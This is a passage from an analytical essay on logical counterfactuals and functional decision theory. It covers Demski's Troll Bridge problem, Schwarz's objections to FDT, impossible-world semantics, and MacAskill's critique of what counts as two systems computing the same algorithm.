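The proposals all recommend taking the $10 once repaired. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which repaired agents still go wrong. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, this means that PA, the agent's own logic, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth +10, crossing when PA is inconsistent is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0.

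Most mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, so crossing looks like a good bet. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff that it can prove, and wades if it can't prove anything better. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA can prove T as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves T and that the agent crosses all the same.
2. It must have found a proof that crossing pays +10, or at least 0. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, which means that PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
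3. In that case, PA also proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is +10", because the "if" clause is false. PA can check that an agent with this proof crosses, so it proves that the agent *does* cross.
4. PA has proved a contradiction. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if PA proves T, then T is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T.

(Demski's post compresses the second and third steps, and a commenter filled in the details.) The agent now has a proof that crossing yields −10 and, unless PA is inconsistent, no proof that crossing yields anything better, so it wades.

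Demski objects to the agent's reason for wading, not to the wading itself. An agent that acts only on proofs could hardly prove that the bridge is safe, because PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). He thinks the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would explode, as though stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

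### Weighing the risk doesn't help

An agent with probabilities should be able to judge that the bridge is probably safe and risk crossing. In Demski's second version, the agent assigns probability zero to anything its logic refutes. It follows the probabilistic chicken rule when it applies, and otherwise takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, wading if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

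Suppose the agent's logic proves T. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading, so it would cross only if the chicken rule forced it to, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if T is provable, T is true, and by Löb's theorem T is provable. The agent is therefore certain that crossing would yield −10, and it wades.

The size of the loss makes no difference. Even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would turn down a gain of 10, because it has given the explosion a conditional probability of 1. The proof-based agent's refusal is excusable because it has no way to take a calculated risk, but the conditioning agent can take one and still refuses.

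Experience may not help either. A learning agent could sometimes cross at random to see what happens, but random crossing also counts as a dumb reason, so Demski's troll blows up the bridge each time. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that uses logical induction might cross safely for a long time, earning +10 every time, then find the proof and never cross again. Demski leaves out the derivation for this case. An agent that learns from rewards without reasoning about logic can do better if it initially expects a high enough reward from crossing. Its deliberate crossings succeed, so it keeps making them.

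Demski calls the result a catch-22. Agents that reason about their own code need something like the chicken rule to avoid taking the $5, but the same rule leads to the proof that stops them from crossing the bridge.

### Which agents cross

An agent that performs graph surgery doesn't need the chicken rule, so it never gives the second troll a reason to blow up the bridge. In the first version, let p be the probability the agent assigns to PA being inconsistent, and suppose its graph has no arrow from its output to the consistency of PA. Setting its output to "cross" then leaves p unchanged, so crossing is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p. The agent crosses if p is below one half, and if p is one in a million, crossing is worth 9.99998.

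The other proposals divide as follows:

| How the agent supposes that it crosses | Five-and-ten | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the highest payoff it can prove | $10 | refuses |
| Conditions, with beliefs that follow every proof and a chicken rule | $10 | refuses |
| Conditions, with beliefs learned from experience that needn't follow proofs | $10 | can cross |
| Sets its output, with no arrow to the consistency of PA | $10 | crosses if p is below one half |
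| Forgets how it decides | $10 | crosses if p is below one half |
| Uses Kosoy's mapping K | $10 | depends on K |

The entry for forgetting applies to the first troll, who cares only about PA. Chris_Leong restricts his method, as a first approximation, to problems where the payoff depends on what the agent does or what others predict it will do. The second troll, however, looks at why the agent crosses, which is one of the things the agent would have to forget.

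Surgery and conditioning disagree here for the same reason as in the example of the enormous number that may be prime. A defender of conditioning could say of that example that no careful reasoner would have such beliefs, but here the belief comes from a valid proof.

By the 2017 paper's standard, an agent should vary "all and only" the things that depend on its function's output, so refusing for this reason is a failure and not just a different version of FDT. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* argues that the consistency of the agent's logic controls its behaviour, not the other way round. An agent that refuses to cross resembles an EDT agent that refuses to smoke because smoking is evidence of a lesion. Demski makes this comparison too, calling Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion".

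Not everyone accepts the standard. Demski reports that some proponents of proof-based decision theory find it perfectly sensible for the agent to think it can control whether PA is consistent in this case, and so call the problem unfair. He agrees that this is the crux. These proponents could draw an arrow from the agent's output to the consistency of PA. Setting the output to "cross" would then make the explosion certain, so equation (4) itself would return "wade". Anyone who allows both graphs therefore has two versions of FDT, one that crosses and one that wades.

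The conditional "if it crosses, the bridge explodes" is also right for a spectator who knows the agent's code. A spectator who sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that the agent's reasoning has broken down and expect an explosion. The same commenter thinks the agent mustn't use this conditional while it is still deciding.

Demski compares the mistake to a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only weak players endanger their queens and that weak players bungle checkmates, so she would bungle this one. She therefore doesn't make the move. Another commenter replied that a weak player may be right to doubt her ability to follow up. Demski conceded this and narrowed his criticism to cases where the only evidence that the player is weak is that she would make this move, and the only thing wrong with the move is that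 a weak player would make it.

### Ways across for an agent that conditions

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski says he can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money, against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. He concludes that EDT gives the correct counterfactuals. But he also calls the Troll Bridge problem "real and concerning", because EDT agents do silly things there.

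Demski's solution is to let the agent learn its expectations from experience, without requiring them to follow from what it can prove. If it has crossed many such bridges safely, it can expect the next crossing to go well even if T is provable. He thinks any solution has to drop some requirement like this one, because an agent whose expectations follow every proof will find the proof of T. A commenter objected that such an agent ignores conclusive evidence and might do so in other situations. Demski answered that the proof is conclusive evidence only for someone who already thinks counterfactuals must respect logical implication. He added that an agent built this way would never find the proof, because the proof depends on the agent believing whatever it proves.

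The same commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reaches the dangerous conclusion. For this to work, the agent would have to know when to stop. Because the proof of T is short, the agent would have to stop early, when its beliefs are least reliable.

Logical induction can also get an agent across the bridge if it is modified to cap how much each trader can bet. With the cap, the market may still assign a sentence a probability below 1 after a proof of it appears, so the argument for T fails. Demski finds this kind of looseness unprincipled. Removing the cap would improve the agent's beliefs about mathematics but lead it to a worse decision.

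No approach can get past every troll. Suppose a troll blows up the bridge under anyone who crosses when PA proves T. The troll's behavior makes T true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem T is provable. Every agent that crosses this bridge gets −10, however it reasons, so an agent that sets nodes in a graph should also refuse to cross. The commenter proposed a similar troll as a general definition of crossing for a bad reason. Demski replied that this begs the question by punishing everyone whose counterfactuals depart from logical implication. His own trolls each target a particular decision theory, and the test is whether that theory's supporters would agree that the reason for crossing was bad.

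### No standard account

None of these accounts has become standard. In a comment on riceissa's post, Demski called logical counterfactuals "wide open", though he mentioned modal decision theory as a concrete proposal that is often discussed. He had put most of his own effort into the view that causal and evidential counterfactuals coincide when properly understood. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he wrote that this was the only coherent framework he had any confidence in, more because he lacked alternatives than because he had seen many bad ones. He no longer endorses that post's direction, according to a note at the top.

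Dai suggests in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that MIRI may have made a mistake by presenting FDT as a clear advance. He thinks academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought reveals problems few people had noticed. The problems he lists include how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals, and whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions. As far as he knows, nobody has definitively solved any of them.

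Kosoy's 2025 work offers a replacement for FDT that needs less input, though it doesn't solve this problem either. In her "disambiguative" decision theory, the agent doesn't need to know which distribution goes with which policy. It has a set of distributions. For each policy, it counts only the losses in outcomes consistent with that policy, and it uses whichever distribution makes those losses largest. Kosoy argues that an agent can learn such beliefs. She also proves that, for a broad class of problems she calls stable, the theory's recommendations match FDT's once the agent has faced the problem enough times.

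The transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor is outside this class. Whether the agent's policy is to leave the $1,000 when box B is full or to take it, finding the box empty is consistent with that policy. The two policies therefore have the same worst case, in which the agent finds box B empty and gets only $1,000, so the theory is indifferent between them. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, an agent that faces the problem often enough will leave the $1,000, as an FDT agent does.

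## The objection that no one has said what the impossible supposition implies

Most of the people who proposed these accounts want FDT, or something close to it, to succeed. Wolfgang Schwarz doesn't. As a referee, he recommended letting Yudkowsky and Soares revise and resubmit their paper, but the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he calls FDT's advice about blackmail "insane", though he admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. (*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the whole debate as an impasse for this reason.)

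Some of his other complaints should worry even people who like FDT's advice. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are unclear about what an agent should suppose, and that nobody has a good model of what would follow from the supposition. In a later comment under his post, he says CDT and EDT have fully precise formulations but FDT is "still only a sketch".

### Doing A, or FDT outputting A

Much of the paper suggests that FDT and CDT define expected utility in the same way, in terms of how probable each outcome would be if the agent performed a given act. If so, Schwarz argues, FDT is a special case of CDT as Gibbard and Harper, Joyce and others conceive it. The two sides would disagree only about which conditionals are true.

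On this reading, FDT requires some strange conditionals. In Schwarz's version of the transparent Newcomb problem, the demon fills the right-hand box if she predicts that the participant will take only that box. Suppose the participant sees that it is empty. It is natural to say that she would get nothing if she took only that box, but FDT would require that she would get a million dollars. Pointing out that one-boxers tend to get rich doesn't help, because the question is what an English sentence means. Schwarz grants that when the predictor is very reliable, there may be another reading, on which the demon would have foreseen the participant's choice and filled the box. But he thinks the ordinary reading is still available, and is more natural when the predictor is less reliable.

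Blackmail shows that FDT can't be a form of CDT in this sense. The mechanical blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. So when the agent supposes that her function returns "refuse", no letter arrives in 99.91% of the scenarios she considers, and she has nothing to refuse. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, she evaluates refusing entirely by scenarios where she doesn't refuse. But "if she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true, so she can't be supposing that she refuses.

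Schwarz advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently and to keep only the supposition about FDT's output. Equation (4) already uses only that supposition. The published text still introduces expected utility through "the hypothetical scenario where the action *a* is executed", so his criticism of the exposition is fair, but anyone who follows the equation knows what to suppose.

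### Everything follows from a falsehood

Mathematicians often suppose impossible things. To prove that there is no largest prime, for example, they suppose that there is one and derive a larger prime. Schwarz observes that mathematicians accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever they can derive B from A, even if B is a contradiction. If FDT's supposition works like this, he says, FDT is "doomed", because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. The supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing would then imply any claim about box B, even that it contains a round square.

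The same thing can happen with probabilities. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker adopted the convention that every claim has probability 1 given an impossible one (McLoone, Grützner and Stuart 2022, *Counterpossibles in Science: An Experimental Study*). Newcomb's problem has four possible outcomes, worth $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing. If the agent's function in fact returns "one box", each of these outcomes has probability 1 on the supposition that it returns "two boxes". The expected utility of two-boxing is therefore $2,002,000, twice the most the boxes can hold. One-boxing is worth only $990,000, so she should switch. But if her function returned "two boxes", one-boxing would be impossible and so worth $2,002,000, and she should switch back.

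Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem, which logicians call explosion, because their agent doesn't derive everything she can from the supposition. She recalculates only what is downstream of it in her graph. Explosion therefore doesn't refute equation (4), but it does show that the graph has to determine where she stops, because logic can't.

### Probabilities that conflict with arithmetic

Even if she stops in the right place, her probabilities may be inconsistent. Schwarz assumes that she remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while she is supposing. If she isn't sure whether 0 = 1, he says, we can't tell what she would conclude. But the axioms entail that her function returns "one box", which she is supposing to be false. She is therefore certain of the axioms and certain that one of their consequences is false. This violates standard probability theory, in which a consequence must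 be at least as probable as whatever entails it.

She can still calculate expected utilities. Once she has set the output to "two boxes", her probabilities for a full and an empty box are 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, so her expected payoff of $11,000 is well defined. The supposition conflicts with arithmetical sentences that her graph leaves out. She may also have broken the rule before she supposed anything, because anyone who is less than certain that 6288 + 1048 is 7336 breaks it, and agents with limited time to think can hardly avoid such uncertainty.

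The incoherence matters more for Joyce's representation theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares say applies to FDT as well as CDT. According to Schwarz, the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities are coherent under any supposition, and that an act is certain on the supposition that she does it. He thinks FDT violates both assumptions. The blackmail case violates the second, because on the supposition that FDT recommends refusing, the agent almost certainly doesn't refuse.

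A defender can meet this last point by letting the options be outputs instead of acts, since it is certain that the agent's function returns "refuse" on the supposition that it does. Restoring coherence is harder, because it requires either treating claims about outputs as having no logical connection with arithmetic or weakening Joyce's notion of coherence, and then proving the theorem again. Yudkowsky and Soares do neither. They argue that Joyce left the choice of supposition open, but if Schwarz is right, Joyce left it open only among suppositions that satisfy his assumptions.

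Without the representation theorem, FDT would have one less argument in its favour, but its verdicts would be the same. Schwarz regards such a theorem as optional and objects mainly because Yudkowsky and Soares claim to have one.

### Conjectures and oracles

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, partly because mathematicians reason comfortably about claims like "the twin prime conjecture is false", which may well be a contradiction. (The conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.)

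These mathematicians don't know whether they are supposing something impossible. They want to know what else to believe if the conjecture turns out to be false, and they would stop asking if someone proved it. *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* claims more generally that whenever a counterpossible isn't trivially true, people read it "epistemically", as a conditional about what they know or should believe. FDT needs more than an epistemic reading, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect their agent to be almost certain that she will one-box, and she still has to work out what would happen if her function returned "two boxes". Reasoning about conjectures is closer to the evidential version of FDT, where the agent conditions on an output that she hasn't yet ruled out.

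Computer science has a better parallel. No algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is valid, and none can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. In *Counterpossibles in Science*, Jenny (2018) argues that if an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could also decide halting. Jenny denies that an algorithm could then decide every truth of arithmetic.

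Computer scientists tell such conditionals apart by imagining a machine with an "oracle", a black box that correctly answers every question about validity, and working out what else the machine could compute. This supposition isn't contradictory, because the oracle isn't an algorithm.

One could try the same thing with FDT by replacing the agent's function, wherever it runs, with a black box that returns "two boxes". This works for an exact twin and for a predictor who runs the agent's program. But if the predictor reasons about the agent in some other way, there is no obvious place to put the box.

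Some experimental evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people manage such reasoning fairly well. McLoone and colleagues showed 86 biologists two counterfactuals based on a well-known biological model, both with "if" clauses that many philosophers would call metaphysically impossible. The biologists consistently treated the two differently. But they had an agreed model to reason from, which an FDT agent lacks until someone gives her a graph.

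### Impossible worlds

Some philosophers evaluate counterpossibles at impossible worlds, so that some can be false. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen 2026) starts from two conditionals about Thomas Hobbes, who thought he had squared the circle. If he had really done so, we would have been surprised, but it seems false that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. The standard semantics makes both conditionals true.

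Huang and Wen divide worlds into normal ones, which obey classical logic, and "anti-logical" ones, which don't have to. Some normal worlds are still impossible in another sense, such as one where gold has atomic number 50, though its atomic number is essentially 79. One can still reason that gold is a metal in that world. In an anti-logical world, a sentence and its negation can both be true without every other sentence being true.

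An FDT agent using this system would have to decide how to classify the world in which her function returns "two boxes". If she keeps all of arithmetic, that world contains a contradiction and is therefore anti-logical, so someone has to stipulate the truth value of every sentence in it separately. If she gives up some arithmetic, she can classify the world as normal and reason about it classically, but she must decide which parts to give up.

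In either case, a "selection function" picks out the worlds that are relevant to a supposition. Huang and Wen put conditions on this function, but many different functions satisfy them. If the agent's function returns "two boxes", box B is empty according to one selection function and full according to another. Their logic therefore shows that an impossible supposition need not imply everything, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's complaint that nobody has explained what this one implies.

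Yudkowsky and Soares could also stay out of the dispute about which counterpossibles are true. They compare an agent's hypotheticals to "notes on scratch paper" that she uses to weigh her options and that needn't describe any possible world. Even if all counterpossibles are true, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson maintains, she can still follow a rule for writing such notes. But to write notes that lead to good decisions, she still needs to know what depends on her function's output.

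### If one output changes, do the others?

Suppose FDT returns B in problem P and B′ in another problem, P′. Schwarz points out that the theory doesn't specify whether an agent who supposes that it returns A in P should also suppose that it still returns B′ in P′. If the output for P′ can change too, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in a different kind of problem.

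Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the transparent Newcomb problem shows how much this matters. Let P be the agent's decision when she sees that box B is empty and P′ her decision when she sees that it is full. The predictor is right 99% of the time and cares only about P′, where the agent's function returns "one box". The agent now sees an empty box and compares her two possible outputs for P:

| Output for "empty" | Output for "full" stays "one box" | Output for "full" changes to match |
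|---|---|---|
| one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| two boxes | $990,010 | $11,000 |

If the output for "full" stays the same, she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If it changes to match, she leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing, because taking it would mean she would also have taken both boxes if box B had been full.

Yudkowsky and Soares keep the other output fixed in this problem and in the smoking lesion, where the agent may be running either of two functions. But in their conclusion they let outputs change together. An agent would gain $1,000,000 from getting fit, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and she values skipping a trip at $1,000. If her later outputs stay at "skip", going today costs her $1,000 and achieves nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she should expect to keep going if she goes today, provided there are "no relevant differences" between the decisions, and so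 she goes. They don't define relevance, though presumably seeing a full box is relevantly different from seeing an empty one, while one gym day is much like another.

The policy-selecting version of FDT solves part of the problem, because it chooses the outputs for everything an agent with given beliefs and goals might observe together. But in equation (4), the agent's probability distribution and graph are also inputs. Another FDT agent, with different beliefs or goals, has a different variable in the graph, and policy selection doesn't determine whether that variable changes too.

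Schwarz's example "Procreation" depends on what the impossible supposition implies. An agent knows that having a child would make her miserable, but she would rather live miserably than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Schwarz argues that FDT recommends having a child, because she might not exist if FDT recommended against it.

He gives no numbers, but suppose a good life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 80, and never existing 0. Suppose also that she would certainly exist if FDT recommended having children, and that she would fail to exist with probability *d* if it recommended against it. Having a child is then worth 80, and not having one is worth 100(1 − *d*). If *d* is above 0.2, she has a child. If her father's output stays the same regardless of hers, *d* is 0 and she doesn't.

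One of Schwarz's commenters says that the case is impossible. The commenter argues that the father's own existence didn't depend on his choice in the same way, so he would have chosen not to have a child, and something about his decision must have been different. Schwarz replies that the agent only has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice. Schwarz is willing to be corrected, but he wants to see FDT properly applied to the case. Applying it requires knowing how the father's output varies with the agent's, which equation (4) takes as given.

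Another commenter describes a plane with three identical autopilots that issue commands many times a second. The plane follows any command that at least two of them give. An autopilot using FDT should suppose that if it turns left, the other two will too. But if it also supposes that all three turned left at every similar moment in the past, it will imagine the plane somewhere other than where the instruments show it to be. The commenter thinks the plane would crash. Schwarz sees the worry but would like a simple example to confirm it.

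If only the output for exactly the same input changes, the past stays fixed. But the other two autopilots' commands also stay fixed if the autopilots' sensor readings differ even in the last decimal place.

### Being a different kind of agent

Schwarz doesn't see why an FDT agent has to suppose anything impossible. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Some possible agents do choose A, even if they don't follow FDT, so this supposition may be false, but it isn't impossible.

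Schwarz's supposition resembles FDT′, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function, *d*, so imagining that the agent has a different function leaves the prediction unchanged. They are right if the predictor would have modelled *d* whatever the agent was like. But Newcomb's predictor studies the agent, so if the agent had always been a one-boxing kind of person, the predictor would probably have predicted one-boxing. Each option therefore has the same value on Schwarz's supposition as under FDT, and the agent doesn't have to imagine *d* behaving differently from how it actually does.

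FDT and Schwarz's alternative can disagree about a twin, however. In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Suppose that the twin grew up on the far side of the universe and happens to reason in exactly the same way, like the alien calculator. If the agent had been a more cooperative kind of person, her twin would have been no different. If *t* is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth $1,000,000*t* and defecting is worth $1,000 more. The agent therefore defects, whereas an FDT agent cooperates. (A clone might be another matter, because whatever made the agent more cooperative might have affected her clone too.)

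If the agent also evaluates her options without updating on what she sees, her choices match those of updateless CDT. So Schwarz's supposition is easier to understand than FDT's, but it leads to a different theory.

Justin Fisher had already developed a theory along these lines in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, which tries to repair an earlier proposal by David Gauthier. Fisher thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He defends his own by arguing that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality.

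Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* puts FDT in the same family as Fisher's theory and one that Christopher Meacham considers. In these theories, an agent chooses an act according to whether agents who do well are disposed to choose it. FDT would then be one member of a family, not a family itself. But if FDT is about dispositions in the causal sense, it should recommend defecting against the distant twin. Yudkowsky and Soares can't accept that without giving up the idea that separates subjunctive dependence from causation.

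Schwarz also denies that a good disposition always leads to rational acts. In his view, an agent who knows in advance that she will face Newcomb's problem should bind herself to take one box if she can. When the time comes, she will take one box without deciding to. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes someone who came to the opposite view. He had been asking which decision would give the best payoff at the time, and concluded that he should have been asking which decision theory would.

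### Which FDT does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the success of FDT agents the main reason to accept the theory. Schwarz replies that their success depends on how one measures it. When the mechanical blackmailer has an error rate of 0.09%, FDT agents do slightly better than CDT agents on average, but far worse among agents who have received the letter. A comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* mocks arguments about who does better in worlds with zero probability. The comment would be a good reply if the blackmailer never made mistakes, but Schwarz assumes that she sometimes does.

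Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. By this standard, a predictor who punishes two-boxing is fair, because any agent can avoid the punishment by predictably taking one box, but a predictor who punishes people for following CDT is not.

Schwarz invented "Newcomb's Revenge" to challenge this distinction. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a demon has put a million dollars in an opaque box if and only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the *original* Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so if the demon is right, CDT agents get $1,001,000 and FDT agents get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such problems because they punish an agent for her behaviour in a different dilemma. Schwarz doesn't see why this punishment is less fair than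 rewarding a disposition to one-box.

Their best answer is that an agent in Newcomb's problem can get the million by choosing well, while nothing she could choose in Newcomb's Revenge would help. But causal decision theorists deny that her choice makes any difference to the million in Newcomb's problem, since the contents of the box are already outside her control. On the causal understanding of "depends", Newcomb's problem isn't fair either. Schwarz adds that if "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT. FDT does best only if "depends" has the meaning FDT gives it.

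Even then, one has to know whether other outputs stay fixed. If an agent's outputs in Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's problem change together, the million depends on her behaviour in Newcomb's Revenge after all. The same question arises for Procreation, which a defender of FDT quoted in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* calls unfair to FDT. His opponent replies that agents who follow CDT still have better lives.

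Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that their definition of a fair problem has difficulties. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. This seems unfair to her, although the punishment depends only on what each agent does. They would rather compare her with a CDT agent who is punished for acting as a copy of a CDT agent does. But they don't know how to find such a counterpart for every unfair problem, or whether one always exists. If FDT is a family, each version needs its own counterpart, because a problem in which FDT-action always loses may be harmless to FDT-policy.

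It also becomes unclear which versions of FDT the claim "FDT outperforms CDT in fair problems" covers. If it covers all of them, there seem to be counterexamples. In the case of the enormous, possibly prime number, an agent using the evidential version of FDT leaves $1,000 that a CDT agent takes, so the CDT agent ends up $1,000 richer whether or not the number is prime. A defender could say that the FDT agent's beliefs weren't accurate, but would then have to explain what makes a conditional probability about unproved mathematics accurate. Other versions only tie with CDT. In Soares's game with the rock, an agent who uses equation (4) and correctly expects to defect against everyone averages 1.2, and so does a CDT agent.

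If the claim is only that, for each fair problem, *some* version does at least as well as CDT, it is too easy to satisfy, because once we know which act wins, we can often find a graph that makes equation (4) return that act. The claim is interesting only if it is about a single version, with a single way of drawing graphs, chosen before anyone sees the problems.

The remaining possibility is that the claim is about a version of FDT that nobody has found yet. In the abstract of *FDT in an evolutionary environment*, Topper treats it as established that FDT can outperform CDT and EDT, and in particular problems it can. Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious about fair problems in general, writing that there "may be" a general-purpose theory that matches or beats all its rivals in them, if someone can formalize fairness. They don't know whether FDT is optimal, or even what optimality would consist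 in, and they expect any better theory to extend FDT. FDT's successes in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion are some evidence that such a general-purpose theory exists, but they can't show which way of completing FDT it would be.

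## The objection that nothing settles which systems compute the same function

With a perfect account of counterpossibles, an agent would always know what to infer from "my function returns 'two boxes'", but she would still need to know what else in the world computes her function. An exact twin presumably does, but it is harder to say whether her brother does, or a friend who can usually guess what she will do. Levinstein and Soares admit that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill denies that there is any objective fact for such a theory to describe.

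### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land. The foreign one is identical except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4. Do they run the same algorithm?

If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and displays its negative, so the algorithms differ. But if people there write a minus sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, both calculators give the answer four and run the same algorithm. MacAskill thinks that no further fact about the two physical processes settles which algorithms they run, because that depends on how someone interprets their inputs and outputs. He argues that even when Newcomb's predictor simulates the agent, FDT recommends one-boxing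 on one interpretation of the simulation and two-boxing on another.

The calculator example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose, as FDT might require, that 6288 + 1048 were 3159. The foreign calculator would then show −3159 whether it was negating the sum or writing it in foreign notation, because its display depends on the sum in both cases. A commenter on MacAskill's post makes a similar point about a simulation that returns "deux boîtes" when the agent returns "two boxes". The agent can still work out what happens when both outputs change together, because translating the simulation's output doesn't change where the money is.

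*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) turns this reply into a definition. Two functions, f and g, are isomorphic if relabelling the inputs and outputs of f gives g. If φ is the relabelling, then g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹, so one can compute g by translating its input into f's terms, applying f, and translating the result back. For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and adds or removes a minus sign on the outputs. φ needn't cover every input and output, so one calculator can have a key that the other lacks.

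### Many computations in one process

Relabelling is so flexible that it leads to a harder problem. MacAskill says that on most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping connects its physical states to the algorithm's states. There are usually many such mappings, so a process can run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to be isomorphic to an FDT agent's algorithm, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different choice. This could change how good each option looked for reasons unrelated to her decision.

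Some of these mappings are easy to dismiss. Suppose a traffic light turns green just as an agent returns "one box". One can match "one box" with green and "two boxes" with red, but only after seeing the light, and the match will probably fail next time. It is reasonable to require a mapping that someone could write down in advance and that holds for many inputs.

The philosopher David Chalmers has a more demanding account of what it takes to implement a computation. Roughly, the parts of a physical system must correspond to the parts of the computation, and the system would also have to go through the right steps if it started in other states. The traffic light fails this test. A reader recommended Chalmers's account in a comment on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The reader thinks there is plausibly a way, in principle,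 to tell whether two systems implement the same algorithm, and that MacAskill's calculators implement the same one.

But Chalmers's account may be too strict for FDT. Because it depends on internal structure, it can distinguish between two calculators of different designs that always give the same sums. Yudkowsky and Soares need these calculators to count as computing the same function.

If only inputs and outputs matter, someone has to decide how many of them must match. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives the example of two negotiators from the same culture who respond alike to a lowball offer but to nothing else. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022), Soares similarly says that a person who has felt the wind on her face isn't instantiated in the past, though her decision algorithm for a simple problem could be. A negotiator considering a lowball offer computes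 both her whole policy, which she may share with nobody, and the small part that handles such offers, which she may share with thousands. Both descriptions are true, but they can lead to different graphs.

Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, agrees that a successful account shouldn't imply that nearly every process runs a great many algorithms, and he considers meeting this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He still expects there to be a fact about which computation a system is running, partly because he thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on it. People who share his view of the mind therefore have a reason to keep looking for an account, but an FDT agent still needs a way to determine which systems compute the same function.

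### A simulation and a statistical sign

A predictor may not compute anything like the agent's function. She might ask only about nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She might know what the agent did in the past, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour so that he will struggle to leave it behind. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT would most naturally treat the link between such predictions and the agent's choice as a mere statistical correlation. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, he argues.

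Compare two predictors who are each right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. One simulates the agent. The other looks only for a gene that is common among one-boxers, and fills box B if she finds it. The agent doesn't know whether she has the gene and gives it a probability of one half. FDT assigns these values:

| How the predictor works | One box | Two boxes | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
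| Simulates the agent | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |
| Looks for the gene | $500,000 | $501,000 | two boxes |

The two predictors have the same record, and with either one, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. If the agent knew that she didn't have the gene, one-boxing would get her nothing and two-boxing would get her $1,000. A commenter says that the English in MacAskill's example likewise have no hope of the million and might as well take the $1,000.

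MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. But Levinstein and Soares had already accepted two-boxing when the predictor looks only at eye colour. Vaniver, a commenter who worked at MIRI and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, defends that answer. He says the agent should ask whether her decision controls the features the predictor uses. If it doesn't, one-boxing gives up $1,000 for nothing. For Vaniver, a simulation is just a realistic way to make the prediction depend on the decision.

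Demski isn't sure that nationality is always out of the agent's control. Imagine a Scot who is inclined to two-box because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. Demski suggests that if her function returned "one box", the other readers might one-box too. Suppose they would, and that the predictor expects each Scot to do what most Scots do. If 70% of Scots two-box, the readers' switch would lower this to 60%, the prediction would stay the same, and she should take both boxes. If only 55% two-box, the switch would lower this to 45%, the predictor would fill box B, and she should take only that box. FDT's advice in the second case depends on whether the other readers' choices vary with hers.

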